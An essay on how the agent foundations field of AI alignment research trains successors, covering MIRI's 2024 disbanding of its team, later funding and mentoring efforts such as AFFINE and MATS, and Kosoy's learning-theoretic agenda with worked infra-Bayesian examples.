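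The policy probably made it harder to enter the agenda from outside, as MIRI itself had predicted, but the other evidence that it weakened training is weak. Demski complained about the speed of research, not specifically about training, and the application figures are from 2017 and 2018, too early to show an effect. Agent foundations also stayed more open than the new directions, with Garrabrant, Demski and Kosoy all publishing substantial work in 2020. MIRI had always hired for it slowly and through personal contact, and newcomers who did get in may even have learned more because their colleagues could speak freely. The policy's clearest effect, which mattered when MIRI changed its mind, was to make the agenda depend more heavily on MIRI, because a larger share of what its researchers knew was in their heads and internal documents.

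### From the 2020 strategy to the 2024 parting

In December 2020 MIRI reported that its main project had "largely failed". Soares was referring to the research directions begun in 2017, particularly the non-public search for foundations that did not rely on current machine learning, though readers have sometimes taken him to mean agent foundations. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main focus, partly because they thought they were moving too slowly to finish before someone built artificial general intelligence. Soares was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

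Some of the project's staff left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved to new experiments. Work on agent foundations continued. MIRI considered becoming a home for many different approaches, which would have suited the team well, but instead went several years without a main plan. Its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022.

By June 2023, Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, had taken over from Soares as head of MIRI. In October, MIRI (2023) announced the new leadership and said that technical research was no longer its top priority and that it was concentrating on public communication. Soares, now president, wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths, although growing public concern about AI had opened some political ones. He, Yudkowsky and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research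 was promising, so the board gave each of them a separate research budget.

In January 2024 MIRI published a strategy that put policy and communication ahead of research. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. It still promised to support various research programmes. In April MIRI's first newsletter since July 2022, written by Harlan Stewart, announced a new team for the technical side of AI regulation. MIRI was hiring researchers for the team, which had two members and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. Two months later, MIRI parted with some of its researchers.

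In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set the team up and backed it inside the organisation. As AI advanced, they had become increasingly doubtful that this type of work would produce significant results in the time available.

MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the team, either by giving it a new focus or by making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. Under sponsorship, MIRI would have received and administered money restricted to the team's work, while the team ran its own affairs. MIRI already had this kind of arrangement with AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. MIRI said only that parting ways "made the most sense". Demski wrote that the discussions, and later his search for grants and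 jobs, took up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

### What MIRI had decided

A leader who closes a research team may believe that the research has no value, that it will not succeed in time, or that it belongs somewhere else. If the research has no value, nobody should fund it. If it is too slow, someone who thinks advanced AI will arrive later than the leader expects, or that governments will delay it, has good reason to continue the research. If it belongs somewhere else, it only needs another organization to host it.

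MIRI's stated reason was time. The newsletter also praised the team's "stellar work", but one would expect that in a farewell whatever MIRI's leaders thought. Demski's account better suggests that people at MIRI valued the research. He wrote that several people, some of them at MIRI, had told him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing. When readers questioned the decision in the newsletter's comments, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that its leaders lacked "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he considered its existence net-positive. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee, expressing a personal opinion, went further and called the team "a slam dunk at the time".

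Organizational fit probably played some part in the decision. A group that campaigns to halt AI development needs different managers and donors from a group of mathematicians. One commenter thought that separation would let MIRI be more controversial without tying the researchers to its politics. Another had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. They thought the team would be healthier if it could raise its own money and set its own agenda.

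Another commenter pointed out a tension in MIRI's position. The purpose of halting AI development is to gain time, and extra time would help research that is otherwise too slow. Even if the plan was for a later, smarter generation to solve alignment, that generation would want as much earlier work as possible. Bensinger did not really resolve this. He said that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to projects that would produce results only after a halt, which leaves MIRI's lack of hope in this particular agenda as the deciding factor. So "not in time" cannot be the whole explanation. MIRI's leaders must also have thought that agent foundations was a worse use of any extra time than the alternatives, or that someone else would pay for it. Fiscal sponsorship would have been a cheap way to hedge, and they did not explain why they rejected it.

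### The effect on people outside MIRI

MIRI had invented the agenda and promoted it for a decade, so its loss of confidence may have discouraged people who never worked there. On this account, many outsiders concluded that any similar approach would fail, while others found MIRI so pessimistic in general that its views didn't help them choose what to work on. They reasoned that if MIRI was right, nothing would work, so they might as well assume it was wrong and study something more tractable.

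Individual examples of the first reaction are easy to find. One participant in an online discussion argued that MIRI had plenty of money and long experience, so its refusal to fund the work should count against other neglected approaches too. Another replied that MIRI's older projects probably wouldn't yield much, but that this was no reason to dismiss every attempt at a theory of agency. A few comments can't establish how many people held either view, let alone how many would otherwise have joined the agenda.

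Treating MIRI's decision as evidence was reasonable up to a point. Outsiders who could not judge the mathematics had to rely on someone else's judgment, and Soares and Yudkowsky knew the work well and had something to lose by giving it up. Soares had also encouraged people to see MIRI's projects as one thing, writing in 2018 that the new directions were closely related to agent foundations and that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new directions either. When those directions failed two years later, it was natural to have doubts about agent foundations too. MIRI's secrecy policy made those doubts harder to resolve, since hardly anyone outside could examine what had failed.

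But MIRI's pessimism was a poor reason to leave agent foundations for a more fashionable agenda, because the same 2020 update said that MIRI was pessimistic about most alignment proposals, including those popular elsewhere. Pessimism about timing doesn't oblige anyone to stop, either. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen says that agent foundations work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, yet he also announces that he, Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat are taking it up again.

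### Mentors without jobs

MIRI did not close the team for lack of money. It received about $6.4 million in 2020 and spent somewhat over $7.4 million, partly on moving staff out of cities during the pandemic. MIRI (2025) said that gifts in 2020 and 2021 had let it go six years without a fundraiser, and it still expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve. Money became a constraint only when MIRI stopped paying the team's salaries. A little over a month after losing his job, Demski had no funding and was asking readers for monthly donations.

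There is also little sign of a shortage of newcomers, at least in 2018, when the summer programme had far more applicants than places. Most of the applicants may not have been suited to the work, since MIRI had wanted researchers who closely matched its taste. But MIRI did not cite a lack of recruits as a reason for closing the team.

A lack of mentors did not end the programme either, since Garrabrant and Demski were still there and still wanted to do the research. Like the machine learning agenda, it ended because of a judgment about its merit. But Taylor stopped after judging her own research problems, whereas at MIRI in 2024 two of the agenda's founders and patrons judged work that its active researchers wanted to continue. Their judgment ended the programme because almost all of those researchers worked for MIRI. Any small agenda based at a single institution runs this risk. More trainees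 at MIRI would not have reduced it, but a second group elsewhere, with its own mentors and funding, might have.

A shortage of mentors may still have contributed earlier by slowing the research. Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope because the work was too slow for the time they thought was left. If the team could have more quickly trained the unusual mathematicians it needed, it might have made faster progress, or it might have had more people stuck on the same problems.

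## Agent foundations since the MIRI team was dissolved

After leaving MIRI, Abram Demski asked readers for monthly donations. He didn't expect them to become his main income, but he liked the idea of taking money from people who already valued his work instead of justifying it in repeated grant applications. Readers urged him to ask for more, and one suggested a tier of $10,000 a month, roughly the cost of employing an alignment researcher. Someone promptly signed up at $500.

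Demski then raised larger sums. According to his *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), the grants and donations he obtained in 2025 covered both that year and 2026, and he began raising money for 2027 in January 2026. He again works with Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, on Jeremy Gillen's team at Resolution.

### The tiling problem as an inheritance

Demski still works mainly on the tiling problem, the question of when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep some desirable property. He told one reader that tiling differs from copying because an AI system might change nearly everything about itself and keep only the features that make it safe. If the new version is smarter, the old one can't predict its decisions in detail and has to trust it on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals.

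An agent that trusts its future choices has no reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it will check the weather tomorrow and then decide whether to carry an umbrella. It could rewrite itself tonight to carry one regardless, but it expects to do at least as well by letting its future self check the weather first, so it keeps its current way of making decisions.

This reasoning fails in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor is about to toss a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor will ask the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor will give the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while one that would refuse expects nothing. But once the coin has landed tails, an agent that takes the result into account and does whatever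 now looks best will keep its $100. Before the toss, such an agent would rewrite itself into one that pays if it could, so its original way of deciding does not tile.

Updateless decision theory avoids the problem by having the agent choose a complete policy using its original beliefs, which it doesn't update on later observations. The agent then has no motive to rewrite itself before the toss. But those beliefs must be good enough to judge every situation in advance, and a real agent, which keeps learning new facts and mathematics, won't have such beliefs.

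Demski's 2024 paper *Understanding Trust* treated self-modification as a separate class of actions that always work and have known effects. In its 2025 sequel, *Communication & Trust*, he gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, which he considers an incremental improvement. He sees an agent's trust in itself as a difficult problem, but a simpler one than a human's trust in an AI. In one project he has offered to fellows, described in MATS's *Abram Demski*, one logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and another represents the progress of AI. The question is when one should trust the other. One could start by having the humans defer to the AI on matters of fact, so that when it gives a claim a probability of 80%, they do too. That would not be enough to let the AI act on their behalf, since it could be right about the facts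 and still have different goals.

Anyone who took over this project could read the theorems, but they would also need to judge whether updateless agents are the right ones to study, which assumption to weaken next, and whether a result about self-trust will apply to people and machines. Demski has tried to make this judgment easier to pass on. He recorded most of his project meetings in 2025, hoping to publish videos that explained the agenda in depth. But he dislikes listening to himself and found the editing hard, and only two videos were online by his January update. The weekly meetings continue, and newcomers can ask to join. They may learn more there than from the videos.

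### Garrabrant's and Eisenstat's research

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) addressed a gap in the theory of causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows showing which variables affect which. Suppose X is the energies of all the particles in a container of gas, Y is their average, and Z is the reading of a slightly unreliable thermometer. Once Y is known, X adds no information about Z. Y can be calculated from X, so once X is known, Y adds no information about Z either. By the rules of causal graphs, these two facts would imply that Z is unrelated to both X and Y. But a thermometer's reading is related to the temperature, so no causal graph can represent all these relationships correctly.

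Garrabrant and his coauthors instead describe every possible situation as a combination of independent factors, like a series of coin tosses. A variable's history is the set of factors it depends on, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap. New information can enlarge a history. If someone learns that two coins landed the same way up, the first coin's history grows to include both, because each now reveals the other. The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors.

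Garrabrant shared equal credit for the paper with Magdalena Wache and Matthias Mayer. Two other coauthors, Leon Lang and Holger Dell, worked at universities. Wache and Mayer must have done far more than follow instructions, but the framework is a new version of one that Garrabrant had already developed, so the paper isn't clear evidence that either of them could lead such work alone. (The MIRI researchers still gave MIRI as their affiliation six months after the team left, probably because they had done much of the work there.)

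Eisenstat has been developing condensation, a theory of concepts. In a talk on 2 September, *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (2026), he proposed an explanation for why people can learn words from each other, and why different neural networks learn representations that correspond to some degree with one another and with human concepts. He models concepts as hidden variables and distinguishes them by which observed variables they contribute to. He proved that, under certain assumptions about information, any two such models approximately match.

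Demski's long review of the theory, *Condensation* (2025), compares it with John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions. Two months later, Demski said the theory was his main reason for hoping to find formal definitions of agency and corrigibility that still hold when an AI changes how it describes the world. *A summary of Condensation* is also available. MIRI's decision therefore did not stop its former researchers from publishing or using one another's ideas, at least after the first difficult months.

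### AFFINE and the search for a new home

In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, one person described spending a few weeks helping the departing researchers look for a fiscal sponsor and plan an organisation. The organisation looked feasible for most of them, but they had not agreed on a leader or an agenda.

This commenter had dropped an open letter against MIRI's decision and now wanted the team to have its own institution and budget. The case for that was strong after MIRI dissolved the team. An institution could also offer a newcomer a salary for several years, which is difficult for a researcher on annual grants to do.

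A second commenter thought it would be a mistake to push the researchers towards a common agenda. Each should pursue what looked most promising to them, and they should converge only if their research led them to. The first commenter mostly agreed, and both were content to begin with an umbrella organisation to handle administration for individual researchers. But this independence makes succession harder, because five researchers with separate agendas need five successors, and someone trained by one of them cannot easily replace another.

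The result was the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. The fund, a grant programme supported by the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave it what a commenter called relatively small amounts. Longterm Wiki, a third-party site that reproduces the fund's table of grants, lists two grants to AFFINE in 2025: $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for a project called Algorithm Design. At $10,000 a month each, the $244,000 total would pay two researchers for a year. In the same round, the AI Policy Institute received more than $1.6 million. The commenter said that agent foundations still had no real home and that researchers were still applying for money separately.

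AFFINE also began training newcomers. Its *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) asked for $179,520 to bring about 35 people to a château in the Czech countryside for a month-long seminar. At least another $60,000 would fund an 11-month fellowship for the most promising participants, though doing this properly for about ten people would bring the total to $1.6 million. By 16 February a private funder had paid for the seminar, but the fellowship still needed money.

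Thirty people attended AFFINE's seminar from 28 April to 28 May. In their retrospective, the organisers thanked 19 mentors, including Demski. Some mentors stayed throughout and others visited. The organisers thought that there were too few truly good mentors for ordinary mentoring to expand much, and that working under a single mentor discouraged the independence they wanted. They built an app where participants could list topics they were willing to explain, and participants learned mostly from each other. Even so, the organisers want to give each participant at the next seminar a mentor for guidance.

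A month after the seminar, participants rated their willingness to recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6. People who had recently spent a month in a château with company they enjoyed would probably give high ratings. AFFINE had warned that it did not expect promising research so soon, so it will take longer to find out whether any of the participants can do such research.

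Johannes Mayer, who later became one of the mentors, had criticised the original plan for not explaining how people become good at alignment research. When he had tried to teach it himself, his students retreated into linear algebra or background reading, where the next step was clear. They needed to learn how to keep working on a confusing question when the next step was unclear. Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the programme, replied that participants would first learn what others had already tried, and that the most promising of them would acquire the research skills over the following 11 months. But those 11 months, which were meant for passing on tacit knowledge, had no funding. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had spent about seven years at MIRI, warned that without that period, much of what people learned in the seminar might go to waste, since learning to approach the problem probably takes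 several years.

After the seminar, AFFINE asked for enough money to pay its three core staff the minimum wage for two months. Manifund, the website that hosted the appeal, lists one donation, of $10,000. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January and still hopes to start the fellowship.

### Other routes into the agenda

AI Safety Camp, which forms small teams around a researcher's project, gave Demski four mentees in spring 2025: Norman Hsia, Hanna Gabor, Paul Rapoport and Roman Malov. Hsia and Rapoport became coauthors of *Understanding Trust*. Demski had drafted the paper the year before, so they joined a project whose main question he had already chosen. The following year AFFINE announced Rapoport as a mentor for its seminar, though the retrospective doesn't list him as one. Rapoport had also been through MATS and PIBBSS, so AI Safety Camp was not his only training.

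Benson-Tilsen mentored Bagiński in 2024 at the summer fellowship run by PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence. Two years later, Bagiński was selecting AFFINE's participants and helping them with their research, as what AFFINE called a sort of secondary mentor. Of the people trained since 2024, he has probably come closest to going from student to teacher. He is not yet a full successor, because he has been teaching the field's existing ideas and hasn't taken over the direction of Benson-Tilsen's research. Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda is a separate programme, also offered to mentor PIBBSS fellows in 2026.

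Alex Altair, once a fellow at MIRI, runs the Dovetail research fellowship with Alfred Harwood. Dovetail's members have included an undergraduate and a master's student. By winter 2025/26 the fellowship was about a year old. In *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow since November, wrote that he was trying to extend results about which agents must contain a world model, and to find a more general definition of one. Altair and Harwood like fellows to write publicly about their projects, which should eventually let outsiders judge what the fellowship has achieved.

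Iliad organises conferences, and in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* it invited applications for about 35 places at a five-day meeting in Pittsburgh in March 2026, the third in a series. Researchers can find collaborators and publish papers through such meetings, as Demski did with both of his papers on trust. But five days is too short to train anyone, and a local student who saw the announcement doubted they had anything to contribute.

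MATS listed Demski as a mentor for summer 2026. He asked for applicants who could read and write proofs, and preferred those who already knew updateless decision theory. These requirements favour people who have already learned the basics elsewhere.

Some training happens outside any programme. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) described learning about natural abstractions from Wentworth. She had left MIRI early in the year and made this her full-time job, while for him it was a side gig. A few hours of his explanations gave her enough to think about for about a week. At that rate, Wentworth could keep several learners busy. However, she was still mostly studying, and a mentor may need more time to judge a learner's original ideas than to explain his own.

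### How many people supervise newcomers

Going by the programme pages, posts and papers described above, five people who work on agent foundations in a broad sense have, since the start of 2025, supervised a particular newcomer for longer than a month or publicly offered to do so. They are Demski, Kosoy, Wentworth, Altair and Harwood. Adding Garrabrant, for his work with Wache and Mayer, and Bagiński, for his role at AFFINE, would make seven. Including all of AFFINE's mentors would raise the total to 23, but many of them specialise in other subjects.

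Five is a minimum, because private supervision often leaves no public trace, but it may still overstate how much experienced guidance is available. *My research agenda in agent foundations*, by a researcher who had worked independently since 2022, describes their research as roughly at the start of a PhD, when someone at a university would be looking for a supervisor.

The five also have different agendas, and only Demski has publicly offered projects on tiling. If he took on four newcomers a year, and 15% of them stayed and 25% of those became mentors, as in the first section's illustrative example, he would train one new mentor about every seven years.

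### Recruiting researchers who are already senior

Since mentors take so long to train, one alternative is to recruit experienced researchers from other fields. Matt MacDermott suggested this in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (2023), a dialogue with Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. He saw many junior people who had read plenty about alignment but had no mentor, and many experienced academics in relevant subjects who knew nothing about the field. Under his "reverse MATS", a junior person would become a research assistant to, say, an information theorist, and together they would look for a connection between their subjects that might grow into a new agenda.

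The junior person would only have to warn the academic about familiar mistakes, not teach agent foundations. MacDermott's example was the assumption that a trained system's goal must be whatever its training rewarded. A busy newcomer might build a research programme on this assumption before discovering the flaw. Someone who had only read a lot about alignment could prevent that, even if reading isn't enough to do the research, just as it wasn't enough to build a working laser in the laboratories Collins studied.

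Ammann agreed that senior outsiders could help but would not have centred the plan on junior assistants. She put more weight on workshops and personal networks that showed academics how their own expertise applied. She had also known people who became absorbed in puzzles about agency that had little to do with AI risk. Gietelink Oldenziel thought academics would want an interesting problem that looked solvable with their own methods, and that money wouldn't persuade them.

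Thomas Kwa objected that field-building has to begin with the problems. He would have preferred a dialogue about which problems in agent foundations matter most, stated as specifically as possible. In his view, a young field settles on a shared approach when researchers with different viewpoints first form a sense of what is important, then try many methods until one solves a lot of it. He thought it was needlessly helpless to bring in newcomers in the hope that they would start completely new agendas.

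Gietelink Oldenziel's description of academics mostly supports Kwa, since nobody can tell whether their methods suit a problem that no one has stated. *Factored space models* is also a small example in Kwa's favour, because it started from a precise failure of causal graphs that university researchers could recognise and work on, whatever they thought about AI risk. Demski's question about two logical inductors is similarly definite. The objection is more damaging to AFFINE, which deliberately steers people away from well-defined problems because it thinks the field has not yet found the right ones. AFFINE might be right, but then it is asking newcomers to do the part of research for which they most need an experienced mentor.

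### Mentors without salaries

Students looking for a supervisor are in much the same position whether a field has unpaid mentors or no mentors, but a lack of salaries can be fixed far more quickly. Within a year of leaving MIRI, Demski was supervising four people. He had obtained new funding by then or soon afterwards, and he continued much the same research. This is consistent with money being the constraint once the team had left.

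The small grants are harder to interpret. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may have had better uses for its money, or its advisers may have shared MIRI's doubts about agent foundations, in which case the small grants reflected their judgment of its merit. Some experienced people are also pessimistic about the whole field. Benson-Tilsen supported AFFINE's appeal but guessed that aligning artificial general intelligence is too hard for humans to manage any time soon.

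There is no obvious shortage of interested newcomers. AFFINE received so many applications for its 2026 seminar that it opened an online version for people it could not accommodate. Online participants could talk to mentors and attend live sessions, but they did not get mentored projects. An online course does not need beds, so the lack of mentored projects suggests that mentors' time was scarce too. This is weak evidence, because AFFINE may have wanted the online course to be easy to run, and many applicants may have been unsuitable.

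Salaries also don't turn every researcher into a mentor. Garrabrant and Eisenstat have both produced substantial work since leaving MIRI, but neither has publicly offered newcomers a place in the way Demski has. All three now work together again on Resolution's team. If a lack of secure pay kept Garrabrant and Eisenstat from teaching, some of the team should start taking on newcomers in the next year or two. If Resolution dropped the team, four of the five supervisors counted above would still be teaching because they work elsewhere, but the one who teaches tiling would again be looking for a job.

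## The learning-theoretic agenda, which depends on one senior researcher

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the learning-theoretic agenda, has tried most of the obvious ways to find successors. Since 2022 she has helped to advertise jobs, organised a prize, mentored MATS fellows, recorded lectures and planned two training programmes of her own. Even so, when she appealed for money to hire a third member, her research group consisted only of her and her long-standing collaborator Alex Appel.

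### A theory of agents with guarantees

Kosoy first described the agenda in 2018 and revised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which she defines as systems that build models of the world and use them to make and carry out plans. Researchers could use the theory to prove that a particular AI design is aligned if certain assumptions hold. She compares this to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, but does reduce the problem to checking the assumptions. She thinks experiments can't replace the theory because, without it, it is hard to know whether their results will carry over to larger or different systems.

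She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones a higher probability, updates on what it observes and takes the actions with the best expected outcome. No computer could run it, and it does well only on average across those environments, with no guarantee for any particular one. Learning theorists usually try to prove a stronger guarantee, that an agent's regret stays small whichever environment it is in. Regret is the reward the agent loses by not knowing from the start which environment that is.

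Some simple environments make such proofs impossible. Suppose in one world action A leads to a permanently good state and action B to a permanently bad one, while in another world the reverse is true. The agent gets one choice and has no evidence about which world it is in, so no learning method can do well in both. Kosoy calls irreversible mistakes of this kind traps.

In another example, the agent earns a reward only by typing the right password. A password of 20 binary digits contains just 20 bits of information but has more than a million possible values, so an agent trying them one by one will need about half a million attempts on average. A theorist therefore can't prove that an agent always learns quickly when it has little information to learn.

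A third difficulty, familiar from embedded agency, is that the real environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. Other agents make this worse, because if Alice tries to simulate Bob while Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, the best-known part of the agenda, mainly to address this difficulty. Kosoy has complained that people often mistake infra-Bayesianism for the whole agenda.

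### Infra-Bayesianism in two small examples

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel through a tunnel or by road. The tunnel earns it 10 points if dry and nothing if flooded, and the road earns it 6 points in any weather. The robot has two models of the weather, one with a 10% chance of a flood and the other with a 60% chance.

| Route | Expected points if the flood risk is 10% | Expected points if the flood risk is 60% | Average | Worst case |
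|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Road | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An ordinary Bayesian who found the two models equally likely would average them and take the tunnel. But an infra-Bayesian would treat them as a single imprecise hypothesis, judge each route by its worst case and take the road.

If the true risk is 30%, the tunnel is worth 7 points, and the robot has given up one point by being cautious. But its worst-case figures hold for any risk between 10% and 60%, so the robot doesn't need to have the exact risk on its list. Abram Demski explained in *Job Offering* (2022) that an imprecise hypothesis has to include the truth, and few enough other possibilities for the guarantee to be useful. If the robot allowed for any risk from 0% to 100%, the guaranteed value of the tunnel would be zero.

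A learning agent holds many imprecise hypotheses at once. One might be that every second digit in a sequence is 0, with no restriction on the rest. If this is true, the agent can learn to rely on the zeros even if no program could predict the other digits. Under suitable conditions, it eventually does as well as an agent that assumed the correct hypothesis from the start.

Updating on evidence is the harder part. Suppose a bag holds two red balls and four others, which are either three blue and one yellow or one blue and three yellow. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the robot wins a prize. Otherwise the robot is told that the ball isn't yellow, and wins only if it correctly guesses red or blue. Before the draw, the robot should plan to guess blue, because that plan wins on any blue or yellow ball, and there are always four of those. A plan to guess red wins on any red or yellow ball,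 and there may be only three of those.

Now the robot learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates both models in the ordinary way, it removes the yellow balls, which leaves two red and three blue in one model and two red and one blue in the other. In the worst case, red now wins two times in five and blue one time in three, so the robot switches to red and abandons a plan it had good reason to adopt.

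The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by having the robot remember how much it stood to win from the yellow balls in each model. With those winnings included, blue still scores four out of six in both models, while red scores only three out of six in one of them, so the robot sticks to its plan.

Kosoy acknowledges that this rule is equivalent to one that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1993. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes even earlier work on sets of probabilities. The main new step was to combine these ideas with the theory of learning from rewards.

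These examples require only adding fractions. The full theory covers infinite sets of distributions over endless sequences of actions and observations, and Demski lists topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis as prerequisites. The theory is groundwork for what Kosoy calls physicalist superimitation, a hypothetical method by which an AI would learn its user's values and act on them.

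### Recruiting people who need no mentor

Kosoy said in 2023 that her programme had many "shovel-ready" problems that people could work on in parallel, and that she would put considerable effort into expanding it. She disagreed, at least about her own programme, with Nate Soares, who had argued that adding researchers to an alignment programme doesn't help much.

By then she had already found that few people could read the work. Demski thought infra-Bayesianism was very promising, but he knew several people who had "bounced off" the existing texts. He had carefully worked through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but still wasn't fluent enough to use the ideas confidently. In March 2022 he advertised for someone who could master the mathematics and explain it, which led to a hire and some new material. By the end of that year Appel had also published exercises,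 and Jack Parker had published a series of videos for beginners. Appel and Kosoy no longer recommend their own *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, partly because its notation is obsolete. They send beginners to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead.

In April 2022 the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli charity with Kosoy on its board, advertised for a mathematician to join her. *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* offered $60,000 to $180,000 a year, funded by a grant from the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme. Applicants needed to have proved original theorems and would have to get results "with minimal or no guidance". Two people with mathematics degrees but less research experience asked about applying or getting help. ALTER told one of them that the job was for people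 who could already contribute at a very high level, but that it was willing to discuss financial support for further study.

ALTER tried again that September with a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the agenda. Entrants had just over a year to produce either a theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected definition with many natural properties. Four judges would each score the finalists from 0 to 4, and a winner needed at least 12 of the 16 possible points. Kosoy's main reason for the prize was to find people to hire, and ALTER saw it as an advantage that the prize would identify researchers who needed little guidance. ALTER promised no mentoring, although Kosoy expected to comment on well-written proposals, and she and Appel answered technical questions online. The prize drew only one entry, which was not good enough to win.

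### Training people with a mentor

Kosoy's mentoring at MATS produced more. In *Agent foundations track in MATS*, she linked to three pieces of work by fellows from her winter 2022 cohort and said the most impressive was still unpublished. One fellow from that cohort, whom she doesn't name, had gone on to a long-term position on the agenda. This may have been Gergely Szucs, who has a mathematics PhD from Stanford and later taught the agenda's basics.

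She mentored another cohort the following winter. MATS's *Agent Foundations* page describes a one-hour group video call each week, replies to messages within a day or two, and detailed comments on drafts. Applicants had to solve mathematical problems, and the ideal candidate could both make vague ideas rigorous and prove difficult theorems. Kosoy also gave this cohort a series of lectures and put the recordings online. They leave out some of the most ambitious topics, including infra-Bayesian physicalism, which superimitation relies on. She also wrote a reading list, which she later said she kept using with her fellows.

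Her fellows have mostly done modest projects. Typically, a fellow took an idea she had sketched, explained it in more detail or more rigorously, and perhaps proved some basic results. This is a sensible way to train people, and it puts some of her unwritten knowledge on paper. But because the projects start from her ideas, they give little evidence of whether a fellow could set the agenda's direction.

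She has had less success with her own programmes. In 2023 she planned a short internship in Israel but postponed it indefinitely because of the war. In February 2025 she proposed a three-month programme for two to four people, with stipends, a two-week workshop and weekly calls. She would do most of the mentoring. *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship* now carries a note that the programme would not run that year for lack of funding, and that anyone who wanted to work with her should consider the PIBBSS fellowship.

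Szucs has taken over some of Kosoy's teaching. *Announcement learning theory online course* describes six weeks of his lectures, four hours a week, for people with the mathematical ability of a mathematics undergraduate. He had worked with Kosoy for two years by then. He and Alex Flint later organised a recorded series on statistical learning theory, with homework. Someone who completed it would have much of the background that Kosoy expects, but would still need a research problem and a supervisor.

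### A group of two

Kosoy, the agenda's only senior researcher, now leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and is still ALTER's director of AI research. She is also a PhD student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion, a university in Haifa, and describes her doctoral and alignment research as "one and the same". Because the mathematics is also university research, people there can judge it whatever they think about AI risk.

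In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy named only herself and Appel as CORAL's team and appealed for about a year's salary and costs for a third researcher, whom she intended to train. The appeal raised nothing. She and Appel had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, with money from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and MIRI. MIRI may have paid Kosoy before it dissolved its own agent foundations team in 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists her project as closed, so ARIA may no longer be funding it.

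The research papers also depend on her. Between May 2024 and June 2025 Kosoy announced three. One was her master's thesis, on repeated choices between options whose payoffs are only imprecisely known. Another, on regret bounds, had Appel as first author, and the third was about learners that may give several answers at once. She is an author of all three. (Her own announcements would tend to miss papers written without her, so this can't establish that there are none.)

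Appel has contributed more than the bylines on the recent papers show. He wrote up much of the original theory, including a definition that ALTER cited in its prize rules as an example of a substantial contribution. He is the person most likely to be able to continue the research without Kosoy. But only Kosoy has publicly offered to supervise newcomers' projects, so the agenda has the usual risks of relying on one mentor.

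### Too difficult, or not promising enough?

It is hard to tell whether people avoid the agenda because it is difficult or because they doubt it. For example, a mathematician who replied to Demski's advertisement had become less excited about rigorous alignment research, and had also tried to learn infra-Bayesianism and given up. They said it was unclear to anyone who didn't already understand it whether it was worth their time. People can't easily judge the agenda's promise without learning the mathematics, which they won't do unless they expect it to be useful.

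The prize is weak evidence that difficulty matters more. A mathematician who found the problems easy but the agenda misguided could still have entered for the money, and apparently none did. But good mathematicians have other work, and few would spend months on a theorem for a chance of payment.

Some people who understand the approach have doubts about it. MATS's advertisement for Kosoy's track linked to an essay called *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*. Demski, however, thought the theory could limit the losses from an agent's bad decisions as well as from its bad predictions, which logical induction had not done. Five sources of funding also suggest that not everyone shared the doubts. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution to alignment, but much less sure that the solution will arrive in time. MIRI gave up on its own team because of the same concern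 about timing.

Lack of money is the best-documented constraint. It stopped the 2025 programme, even though Kosoy was willing to mentor, and it left CORAL without a third researcher. A lack of suitable candidates may be another constraint, since the first likely cause of failure Kosoy listed in her appeal was not finding anyone suitable. Funders' doubts about the agenda's merit may also have contributed to the shortage of money.

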